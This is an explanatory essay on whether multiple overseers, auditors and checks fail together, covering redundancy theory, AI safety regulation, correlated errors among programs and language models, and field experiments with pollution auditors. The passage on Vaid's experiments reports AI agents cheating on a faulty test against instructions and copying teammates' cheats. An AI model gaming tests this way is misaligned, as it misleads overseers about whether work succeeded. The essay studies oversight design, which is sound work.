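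The volunteer's dilemma, a standard game, shows how much damage overseers can do by leaving the work to others. Suppose that every overseer gains 10 points if anyone catches a danger, and that each overseer who investigates loses 3 points. A lone overseer will always investigate, since the gain is larger than the loss. If there are several overseers and they can't agree who should investigate, each will be tempted to wait. The game reaches equilibrium only when waiting and investigating are equally attractive, which requires a 30% chance that all the others do nothing.

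| Overseers | Chance that each investigates | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 70% | 9% |
| 3 | 45% | 16% |
| 5 | 26% | 22% |

More overseers make it more likely that nobody investigates. These figures assume that a single investigation always finds the danger, so a second one has no value. If each investigator would miss half the dangers, the extra overseers might still be worth having. The problem goes away if one overseer is assigned the job, or if only the one who finds the danger gets the credit. A system with many routes therefore needs clear duties, and sharing all the credit for safety among the participants could be a mistake.

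Todd Aagaard's *Regulatory Overlap, Overlapping Legal Fields, and Statutory Discontinuities* (2011) offers some evidence of how real agencies share a field. It examined six cases involving the US agencies for environmental protection and workplace safety. The same fumes can fall under workplace law inside a factory and environmental law once a fan blows them outside. As the title suggests, Aagaard paid close attention to places where the two agencies' statutes don't fit together. Lawmakers can fix this problem without abolishing either agency. Six cases from one pair of agencies can't show how common such problems are.

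Overlapping agencies can also produce too many rules, because each agency takes the blame for accidents in its own field while the company and its customers bear most of the cost of complying. If five agencies each add a three-month review of a new product, each review might be worthwhile by itself, but together they would delay the product by up to 15 months without anyone having decided that this was the right length. In models of underwork, agencies tend to do too little because they share the credit and bear the cost themselves.

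### When more guards mean less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear sites. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) gave three reasons why more guards could make the sites less secure.

The first problem is hidden common failures, where an extra component can bring a new danger that destroys the whole system. Sagan's example is an aircraft engine, which can keep a plane flying when another engine stops but can also explode and bring the plane down. Suppose each engine fails on one flight in 1,000, 40% of failures destroy the plane, and the plane can otherwise fly on one working engine. With one engine, the chance of losing the plane is 0.10%. A second engine reduces it to 0.08%, but a third raises it to 0.12% and a fourth to 0.16%. Sagan reports that Boeing used this kind of analysis when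 it chose two engines for the 777.

Adding guards to a site raises the chance that one of them works for the enemy. If each guard has a 1% chance of being an infiltrator, a site with 5 guards has about a 5% chance of employing at least one, and a site with 20 guards has about an 18% chance. In the beta-factor model, extra safeguards eventually stop helping, but here they do harm because any guard could be an infiltrator. The same could happen in AI oversight, since every outside evaluator with access to an unreleased model gives spies another target.

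Sagan's second reason is that guards may shirk because they think a colleague will raise the alarm, as in the volunteer's dilemma. His third is overcompensation, where people take more risks because they feel safer. He gives the example of child-resistant aspirin bottles, which led some parents to be less careful about where they kept them. An AI company that trusts its outside testers might similarly cut its own testing or release a more dangerous model.

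*Risk Analysis* published replies to Sagan in the same issue. Matthew Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that it is wrong to treat guards as independent components. He thought the problem extended well beyond nuclear sites to almost any decision about how many people to assign to a critical task, and that Sagan had not listed all its causes. John Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, drew attention to the gap between how engineers design a system and how people run it. A design rests on assumptions that may not hold in practice. Carroll therefore wanted to combine good design with accountability, a safety culture and learning from experience.

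Neither reply rejects redundancy. Sagan's argument doesn't justify rejecting it either, because it shows that extra guards can do harm but not how often they do. Navid Ghaffarzadegan's later paper *How a System Backfires* (2008) used a computer simulation to add guards to a simple security system. It found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common failures. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, however, and real guards may behave differently.

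Ted Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, complained that an earlier article in the same journal, apparently Sagan's, had exaggerated the pitfalls of redundancy. Yellman separates cascading failures, in which one component brings down another, from failures with a common external cause. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Diversity helps against a common cause such as a power cut, but a cascading failure such as the exploding engine calls for a shield around each engine, or fewer engines. For overseers, the equivalent of the shield would be to limit what each evaluator can copy or change.

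### A safety rule that makes AI less safe

Companies, like agencies, can leave work to one another. Often one company develops a general-purpose AI model and another adapts it for a particular setting, such as hospitals. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) models how a safety rule for one company changes what the other does. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Benjamin Laufer compares the problem to food safety, where suppliers could take less care if only restaurants had to inspect ingredients.

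In the model, published in the journal PNAS in July 2026, the developer first decides how much to invest in safety and performance. The second company sees the result and decides how much to add. The two companies share the revenue from the finished product. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, for the finished product, or for both.

The first version of the paper, which Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari posted in March 2025, includes a simpler game in which companies invest only in safety. Each unit of safety in the finished product brings in one unit of revenue, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the companies split the revenue equally, the results are as follows.

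| Rule | Developer adds | Second company adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Second company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Product must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and product 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In this example, the product would reach a safety level of 0.50 without a minimum. A minimum of 0.49 lowers safety because the developer can stop investing in it and rely on the second company to make up the shortfall. The second company then does just enough to comply, with almost no profit left. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, by up to a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer would lose too much revenue by cutting back. A minimum of 0.60 for the product raises safety but leaves the second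 company with no profit.

The fourth rule doubles safety and raises both companies' profits. Without a rule, both would gain if each invested more, but neither can trust the other to do so. A minimum for both solves this problem, much as an enforceable contract would.

The full model, with performance as well as safety, gives the same two results under certain conditions. Laufer and colleagues prove them in a June 2025 preprint for costs that rise with the square of investment. The conditions depend on how investments in safety and performance affect each other's cost. Let kₚ and kₛ describe how expensive performance and safety are for a company, and vₚ and vₛ how much revenue a unit of each brings in. Let m describe how much investing in one raises the cost of the other, so that m is negative if they make each other cheaper. The key limit is

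L = the smallest of √(kₚkₛ), kₚvₛ/vₚ and kₛvₚ/vₛ

- If m is below L for both companies, a minimum for the finished product alone, set just below the safety it would have reached anyway, lowers safety.
- If m is between −L and L for both companies, minimums for both, set slightly above what each stage would have reached anyway, raise safety and both companies' profits.

When m is below L, it is negative enough that both companies would invest in safety and performance even without regulation. Forcing them to do more may therefore not raise their profits, which is why the second result needs the extra limit. In the model, a rule for the developer alone never backfires, and neither does a rule for the finished product that demands more safety than the product would have had without it. A wider range of rules backfires when the developer keeps a larger share of the revenue.

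Laufer and colleagues stress that these results show what can happen and don't measure the effects of any existing law. Their proofs cover one developer and one other company, so they leave out competition, in which a developer that cuts back on safety might lose business to rivals. The backfiring result also holds only if customers will pay for safety. If customers would pay nothing to prevent a certain harm, companies would invest nothing in preventing it, and a weak rule would have no voluntary effort to displace. That could be true of many catastrophic risks, which fall mainly on people who never bought the product.

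## Laboratory experiments on whether separate checks fail together

Researchers can test whether computer programs fail together by running many of them on the same inputs and recording every failure. They have done this with programs written by people and by AI, and have compared the mistakes of AI models in a similar way. Nobody can run a similar experiment on regulators by showing a thousand of them the same dangerous AI system and counting how many miss the danger.

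### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known experiment tested N-version programming, the majority-vote method for software that Butler and Finelli later analysed. By the mid-1980s, engineers already relied on forms of it. Two separately written programs controlled the wing flaps of the Airbus A310, and Swedish railways turned signals red if two programs disagreed. Engineers hoped that the chance of the programs failing together would be the product of their small individual failure rates, and therefore tiny.

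In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide whether an imaginary anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The program first had to check 15 conditions on a set of radar points, such as whether they fit inside a circle of a given size. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and every student got a different set so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all the programs.

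Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. They estimated that a million inputs represented about 20 years of real use.

Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed on about 1% of inputs (9,656). But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post on the experiment, calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

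Failures shared by three or more programs are even harder to explain by chance. They occurred on 704 of the million inputs, but would be expected on fewer than one if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Programs written far apart also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would probably have had no failures in common.

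### Why the programmers made the same mistakes

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved more than one program. One was in a test of whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can test this by measuring the angle at one of the points. If the points are in line, the angle is 180 degrees at the middle point and zero at either end. More than one programmer forgot one of these two cases. This made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37 of the same inputs.

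Four other programmers shared a mistake, but their programs rarely failed together. They compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail when the computer rounds its numbers. The fault made each program fail between 71 and 206 times, but more than one of them failed on only eight inputs. In other cases, two programs with seemingly unrelated faults failed on the same inputs because those inputs sent both programs down unusual paths. The number of mistakes that programs share is therefore a poor measure of how often they fail together.

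The most likely explanation is that some parts of the task were hard for everybody. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers what had given them the most trouble, they gave surprisingly similar answers. Testing may have made the overlap worse, since it tends to catch individual slips but miss misunderstandings that many people share.

### The dispute, and how much voting still helped

The experiment angered supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent it, and several of his former students. They said that the programmers were students following no rigorous method, that the testing was inadequate and the problem too small, and that UCLA's own experiments had produced different results.

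Knight and Leveson answered these points one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about five years after first presenting their results. They wrote that their programs had failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they conceded that UCLA might have chosen harder inputs. The later UCLA experiment, they noted, had counted identical faults and never tested whether failures were independent. They added that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, had since tested 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's and rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent.

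The complaint about the programs' size has some merit, because they were at most about 1,000 lines long and the original paper said that the result might not extend to other problems. The complaint about the use of students is weaker, because a program by an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience had failures that coincided with those of a program by a Virginia student with no professional experience.

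*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) gives a better reason for caution. The missile program combines many conditions with "or", so a mistake in one condition stays hidden whenever another condition is true. Hidden mistakes in different programs then tend to cause failures on the same inputs. Bishop thought this could raise joint failures by a factor of ten or even a hundred, which would make the missile program something of a worst case. But joint failures also limited the benefits of voting in later experiments where mistakes were unlikely to be hidden in this way.

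Knight and Leveson found that N-version programming substantially improved reliability, but by far less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. Their reply reports an average failure rate of 0.07% for a single program and 0.004% for three programs voting, an improvement of about 18 times. With independent failures, three programs voting would have failed on about one in a million inputs, an improvement of more than 600 times.

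| Experiment | Programs compared | How much less often three voting programs failed than one |
|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, missile launch | 27 | About 18 times |
| NASA, aircraft sensors | 20 | 4 times according to Bishop; about 30 times on the figures in Knight and Leveson's reply |
| Later flight-control experiment reviewed by Bishop | 12 | 13 times, or 58 if the voting also corrects errors |

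Bishop's review also includes a case in which diversity reduced joint failures more than independence would. In programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor, some pairs of faults never caused a joint failure, because one fault could produce only a wrong "yes" and the other only a wrong "no". Two overseers could complement each other in the same way if one tended to raise false alarms and the other to miss dangers. They would seldom be wrong about the same project, but somebody would have to settle their disagreements.

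### Repeating the experiment with AI programmers

AI has made it cheap to write many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had 23 AI models write programs from the original missile specification, using five coding tools and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. Over half of these never failed in a million inputs, but the others failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent.

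Using a different tool often did not prevent shared failures. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different tools in which both sometimes failed, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, they used the circle that passes through all three, which is too big when the points form a long, flat triangle.

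Having the programs vote in threes reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Much of this reduction came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. If the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed less than once.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, reported in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, with twelve AI models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and the figure dropped below 30% when all the programs came from the same model. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of programming language or the wording of the instructions, so adding a different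 model is worth much more than adding another copy of the same one.

### Models from different companies make the same mistakes

Auditors increasingly use AI to examine AI, as the evaluator METR did when it used an OpenAI model to study OpenAI's agents. Using another company's model may be a weaker precaution than it seems.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of language models. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

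Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for accurate models agreeing more often because they are both right. If the trend continues, people will rely more on AI checkers as mistakes become harder to spot, while the checkers' remaining blind spots become more alike.

A second or third forecast can add little when forecasters' errors are correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Averaging the predictions of three equally good forecasters cuts the variance of the error (a standard measure of its size) by 67% if their errors are independent, by 53% if the correlation is 0.2, and by only 15%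 if it is 0.77.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

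This gives overseers a reason not to dismiss a lone dissenter. If one AI reviewer out of fifteen objects to a system, it might be the only one that noticed the problem. But when fifteen models answer multiple-choice questions, some correct answers will be lucky guesses, and investigating every dissent would produce many false alarms.

### AI judges favour answers like their own

Shared mistakes also distort the scores that AI models give one another, because a model acting as judge will mark a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

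Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on questions without showing them the correct answers. One judge, from the Qwen family, rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model did better when both took the same questions as a multiple-choice test. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. A judge from another company can therefore still be biased toward a model that makes similar mistakes.

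More recent models show a related bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. The bias ranged from 0.32 to 2.94 places. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias slightly, so hiding the names does not remove it.

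As *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out, a judge that prefers answers from its own model family may be right that they are better. Ansari and colleagues address this by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. However, they can't tell whether a model's bias extends to related models, and doctors had not finished checking the rankings.

The bias doesn't appear in every test. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests whether models respond safely on matters of child safety, found no strong pattern of judges scoring models from their own family more leniently. An auditor who uses AI judges would need to check for bias on the particular task by comparing the judges' marks with people's marks on some of the answers.

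### When the checkers can see each other

Knight and Leveson's programmers failed together without any contact. In other settings, contact itself creates the dependence, and the remedy is different.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads among AI agents, models that use tools and carry out tasks with little human direction. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, and Vaid fixed the designs and predictions in advance. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to report if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if, for example, it wrote a program that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

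Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams whose members could read one another's earlier work, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. That comparison may exaggerate the effect, because cheats would have appeared more often on problems that invited cheating. Vaid then ran a stricter experiment that controlled which earlier work the agents saw. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% in the model used for most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% and 17% to 58% in two others. The 44% baseline was high because the instructions said that work which passed the tests would be accepted, and this encouraged cheating by itself.

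Rejecting the cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheats in the record copied them. Agents could still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. When an honest agent warned the team about a cheat before anyone had accepted it, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came after the cheat had been accepted.

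These results don't apply to all models or all tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In large networks of agents, cheating spread between neighbours on one problem, but all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on the next. The agents were doing the work rather than overseeing it, so the experiments don't show that auditors would copy one another's errors. They do show that a model that behaves well when tested alone may behave badly in a group, so an evaluator needs to test it both alone and in a group.

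People who check machines can lose their independence in a similar way. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reviews several studies of this. Parasuraman and Manzey found that both experts and novices become less watchful when they monitor a usually reliable machine. Training did little to prevent this, but people paid more attention when the machine's reliability varied. In an experiment by Perry and colleagues, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to think their code was secure.

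Similarly, the guards in Scott Sagan's argument relax because they expect a colleague to raise the alarm. Buçinca and colleagues found that making people form their own judgement before they see the machine's partly remedies the problem. An auditor could likewise reach a conclusion before reading the company's test report or another auditor's findings. But people may treat a colleague's work differently from a machine's, so the size of the effect could differ.

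### From programs to institutions

The failure rates in these experiments can't be applied to auditors, courts and regulators. Every programmer in the missile experiment did the same task with the same information, whereas a whistleblower may know about an order to hide a test result that no outside evaluator would see. Such differences should make institutions' failures overlap less. But the experiments left out some of the strongest reasons institutions fail together, such as a shared funder or political pressure. They also measured only whether a check gave the right answer, not whether anyone had the power to act on it.

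The finding that separate organisation doesn't guarantee independence carries over much better. Ghanem cites the engineering standard IEEE 1012, under which a verifier is independent if it is separate from the developer in its technical work, management and finances. A verifier could meet all three conditions and still use the same AI model as the developer, or a model trained on much the same data. Ghanem expects AI systems that write, defend and test software to share blind spots for this reason, but says nobody has yet measured these shared blind spots across all three roles.

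Shared instructions probably also make separate checks fail together. In one of the reactor-control experiments that Bishop reviewed, errors in the shared specification caused 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after testing. Similarly, auditors who use the same safety standard could all miss whatever it leaves out.

Ghanem proposes a way to measure some of this dependence. An evaluator would plant known flaws in a set of programs and record how many the checker misses, then repeat the test with flaws made by the developer's AI. If the checker missed 10% of the planted flaws and 30% of the AI's, it would be three times as likely to miss the flaws it is meant to catch. The test works only for flaws that somebody has already identified, so it could not reveal a blind spot shared by everyone involved.

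## Field experiments with auditors and inspectors

Factories are easier to study than AI companies because there are thousands of them and a second inspector can measure the same chimney's emissions again. Economists have therefore run field experiments on working auditors and inspectors, whose clients and bosses may not welcome an honest report.

### Auditors whom the factories chose and paid

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, decided that official inspections were not controlling pollution. It added a second check by requiring plants likely to pollute heavily to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor measured the plant's air and water pollution and reported to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

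Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe the scheme's strict rules in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. The board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plant still chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more work.

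An honest audit of a typical textile plant took three visits a year plus laboratory tests, and cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, and both auditors and plants said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000. At these prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The board thought the reports were useless and hardly reviewed them. Industry then went to court to abolish the audits, partly because the board wasn't following up on them, and lost.

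### Changing who hires the auditor

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 plants that had to hire private auditors in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A control group of 240 plants kept the old system, and 233 plants, chosen at random, received a package of changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
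- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some control plants, whose auditors did not expect it. This gave two readings of the same pollutant at the same place, one from the auditor and one from a college the plant had not hired.

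| Share of readings that met the legal standard | Plant hires the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as meeting the standard. The reforms cut such false reports by about 80%.

The pattern of the false readings suggests that auditors invented many of them. For airborne particles, 73% of the control group's audit readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors did. Auditors who skipped the measurement apparently wrote down a number that would pass without attracting attention, even for some very clean plants.

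Part of the gap could have arisen even if auditors reported honestly, because they arranged their visits in advance and a plant could switch on its filters for the day, while the colleges arrived unannounced. But advance notice would not explain why so many readings sat just under the limit, and auditors in the reformed system also arranged their visits in advance.

The reforms did not end false reporting. Of the particle readings that auditors took at reformed plants, 39% still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

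### The same auditors under both systems

Attracting more honest auditors can't explain the reforms' effect, because the same firms reported differently under the two systems. Nine of the 42 audit firms in the first year and 15 of the 34 in the second worked under both systems at once, which let Duflo and colleagues compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the standard at plants it had been assigned than at plants that had hired it. The difference across all firms was 15 points. When the comparison also takes account of the colleges' readings, the difference within firms is similar to the overall one but less certain, because far fewer readings are available.

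Gujarat's auditors were separate businesses with their own staff, but they erred in the same direction because they all depended on the plants for work. Better qualifications would probably not have helped much, since the same firms reported more honestly as soon as the arrangement changed. Gabriel Weil sees the same problem of dependence in letting AI developers hire their own verifiers.

Gujarat's experience also casts doubt on the popular remedy of making companies change auditors regularly. Its three-year limit already forced plants to change auditors, but each plant chose its next one. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission recommended regular changes for American company auditors in 2002, though Congress did not adopt the proposal.

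Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of their package contributed, because they had too few plants to test the parts separately. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money without auditing more carefully. If their work is checked but plants still choose their auditors, auditors can still benefit from a reputation for leniency. And if an assigned auditor's fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements, the auditor has a reason to skip them.

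Higher pay alone was probably not enough to make auditors report honestly. The fee rose by about 21,000 rupees, but doing the work properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than not measuring at all. An auditor who cared only about this year's profit would have kept inventing readings. The risk of losing future work may have made honest reporting more profitable over time.

Some evidence suggests that rechecking and the accuracy bonus each had an effect. In the control group, auditors reported more accurately after a college had re-measured one of their plants. At the reformed plants, auditors' readings were higher than the control group's from the first season, before the bonus existed. They rose another 0.26 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary) when the bonus began. But everyone in the reformed group became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so another change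 that year could have caused the rise.

The board later included random assignment, fixed fees and rechecking in a revised scheme dated January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the experiment. India followed in August 2025 with national Environment Audit Rules, which include provisions for assigning auditors at random, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. But companies can still hire their own auditors to check their compliance, and experts quoted in Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) think the national scheme's integrity will depend on how independent the auditors are.

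### Why honest reports made some plants cleaner

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution again at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with reformed audits. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre, since one standard deviation was about 203. The legal limit was 30 milligrams per litre, and the average plant's level was more than six times the limit.

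The improvement was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution, and it came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings that met the standard rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The average effect depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings, and it falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had a history of violations.

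Only the dirtiest plants responded, probably because an honest audit exposed them to much harsher penalties than plants slightly over the limit. When the board's own inspectors found a plant less than 1.5 times over the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's water or electricity in fewer than 10% of cases. For plants more than ten times over, it did so in more than 70%. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected about one in ten of the plants in the study.

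The experiment did not vary the penalties, so it can't prove that they caused the improvement. But the pattern is consistent with the distinction between detecting violations and compelling plants to fix them. If the board had never closed or disconnected a plant, the reforms might have produced accurate reports without cleaner water. Even with the threat of closure, around three in ten plants in both groups filed no audit in a given year. Some had legitimate reasons, such as a change of product, but others risked the penalty.

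The reforms still seem to have been good value. Duflo and colleagues put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300, though they call these figures tentative. They also warn that auditors and the people who recheck their work might learn to collude over a longer period.

### Twice as many inspections

The same researchers ran a second experiment in Gujarat at the same time, on the board's own inspectors. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report that they doubled the rate of inspection at 480 of 960 plants and chose at random which of the 480 would get each extra visit. These plants complied only slightly more often than the others.

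The design guarded against one possible reason for this result, that officials ignored what the extra inspections found. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which reports came from plants in the experiment. In their supplement to the paper (2018), Duflo and colleagues found no sign that officials treated the two groups differently when inspectors' findings were the same.

The more likely reason is that the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. When the board chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the board chose. Suppose 10% of plants are extreme polluters. Twenty random visits would reach two of them on average. If the board used past readings to pick a group in which 30% were extreme polluters, 20 visits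 would reach six on average.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection assigned by the board reduces pollution three times as much as a random one. This figure comes from a model fitted to the experiment, because nobody directly compared extra targeted inspections with extra random ones. They also conclude that the board had poor information. It chose targets much better than chance, but better measurements would have improved its choices.

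Even a well-targeted inspection only begins the process of correcting a violation. At one plant described in the supplement, the board inspected in September 2008 and ordered closure four months later. The plant then installed equipment, but the board found it inadequate and ordered closure again. The plant changed its production process, and the board withdrew the order in June 2009, more than nine months after the first visit. The researchers also tested a reminder letter, which had no clear effect on pollution.

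The two Gujarat experiments overlapped, so 116 plants got only the audit reforms, 120 got only the extra inspections, 117 got both and 120 got neither. Comparing these groups could show whether audit reforms and extra inspections reinforce or replace each other. But the 2013 paper left plants with extra inspections out of its pollution results to isolate the effect of the audit reforms, so those results can't be used to make that comparison.

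### Random inspections in California

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace-safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the agency had not inspected, and found that the inspections reduced injuries with no detectable job loss.

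The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims instead of from the injury logs that employers must keep. Inspectors often tell employers to keep fuller logs, so an inspection can make a workplace look more dangerous when only its record-keeping has changed. After the federal safety agency fined a few large factories millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large factories more than doubled.

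In testimony to Congress about the study, Levine (2012) said that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The improvement seemed to last for at least five years. The study found no harm to the businesses. Its best estimate for sales was almost no change, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%, so it could not rule out moderate harm.

Levine described the study as a randomised trial, but the US Department of Labor disagreed in a review. Levine and colleagues did not know which workplaces had been in the draw but were not selected, so they had to build their own comparison group from workplaces in the same industry and region. Inspectors also had some discretion over which selected workplaces they visited. The department therefore rated the evidence "moderate", though it found the method sound and noted that injuries had followed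 similar trends in both groups before the inspections.

### More, better-paid or better-targeted checking

California's result is consistent with Gujarat's. The California study compared inspected workplaces with ones that had gone at least two years without an inspection. Gujarat's experiment added visits to plants that already had about one a year on average, and many of the extra visits went to plants that the board had left alone because it expected them to be fairly clean. Cal/OSHA also limited its random inspections to dangerous industries, which is a form of targeting. A first inspection of a dangerous workplace may therefore be worth much more than a second inspection of a fairly safe one.

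The two settings also differ in who benefits when a problem is fixed. Injury claims cost the Californian employers about $25,000 a year on average, so a safer workplace saved them money. A plant that stops polluting a river pays for the equipment, while people downstream get most of the benefit. An employer who learns of a hazard may therefore fix it without much pressure, but a polluter probably needs the threat of a penalty.

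None of the three experiments tested higher pay for overseers by itself. The audit reforms made the largest difference to what a regulator could know. They changed who chose and paid the existing auditors, and the only layer they added was a recheck of a fifth of the readings.

Random assignment helped in the Gujarat experiment on auditors because plants would have used the power to choose their own auditors to avoid scrutiny. It wasted effort in the experiment on inspections because the board had been choosing which plants to inspect in order to find polluters, and random assignment took that choice away. A regulator could send more checks to the companies that worry it most while preventing any company from choosing who checks it. It could also keep a few random checks to find dangers it had not thought to look for.

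### When nobody can measure again

An AI regulator could copy some of the Gujarat package by assigning auditors to developers and paying the auditors a set fee from a fund to which all the developers contributed. Random assignment would be more limited, because there are only a few frontier developers and few auditors with the skills to examine them. An auditor also needs time to learn a developer's systems. For complex work of this kind, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year.

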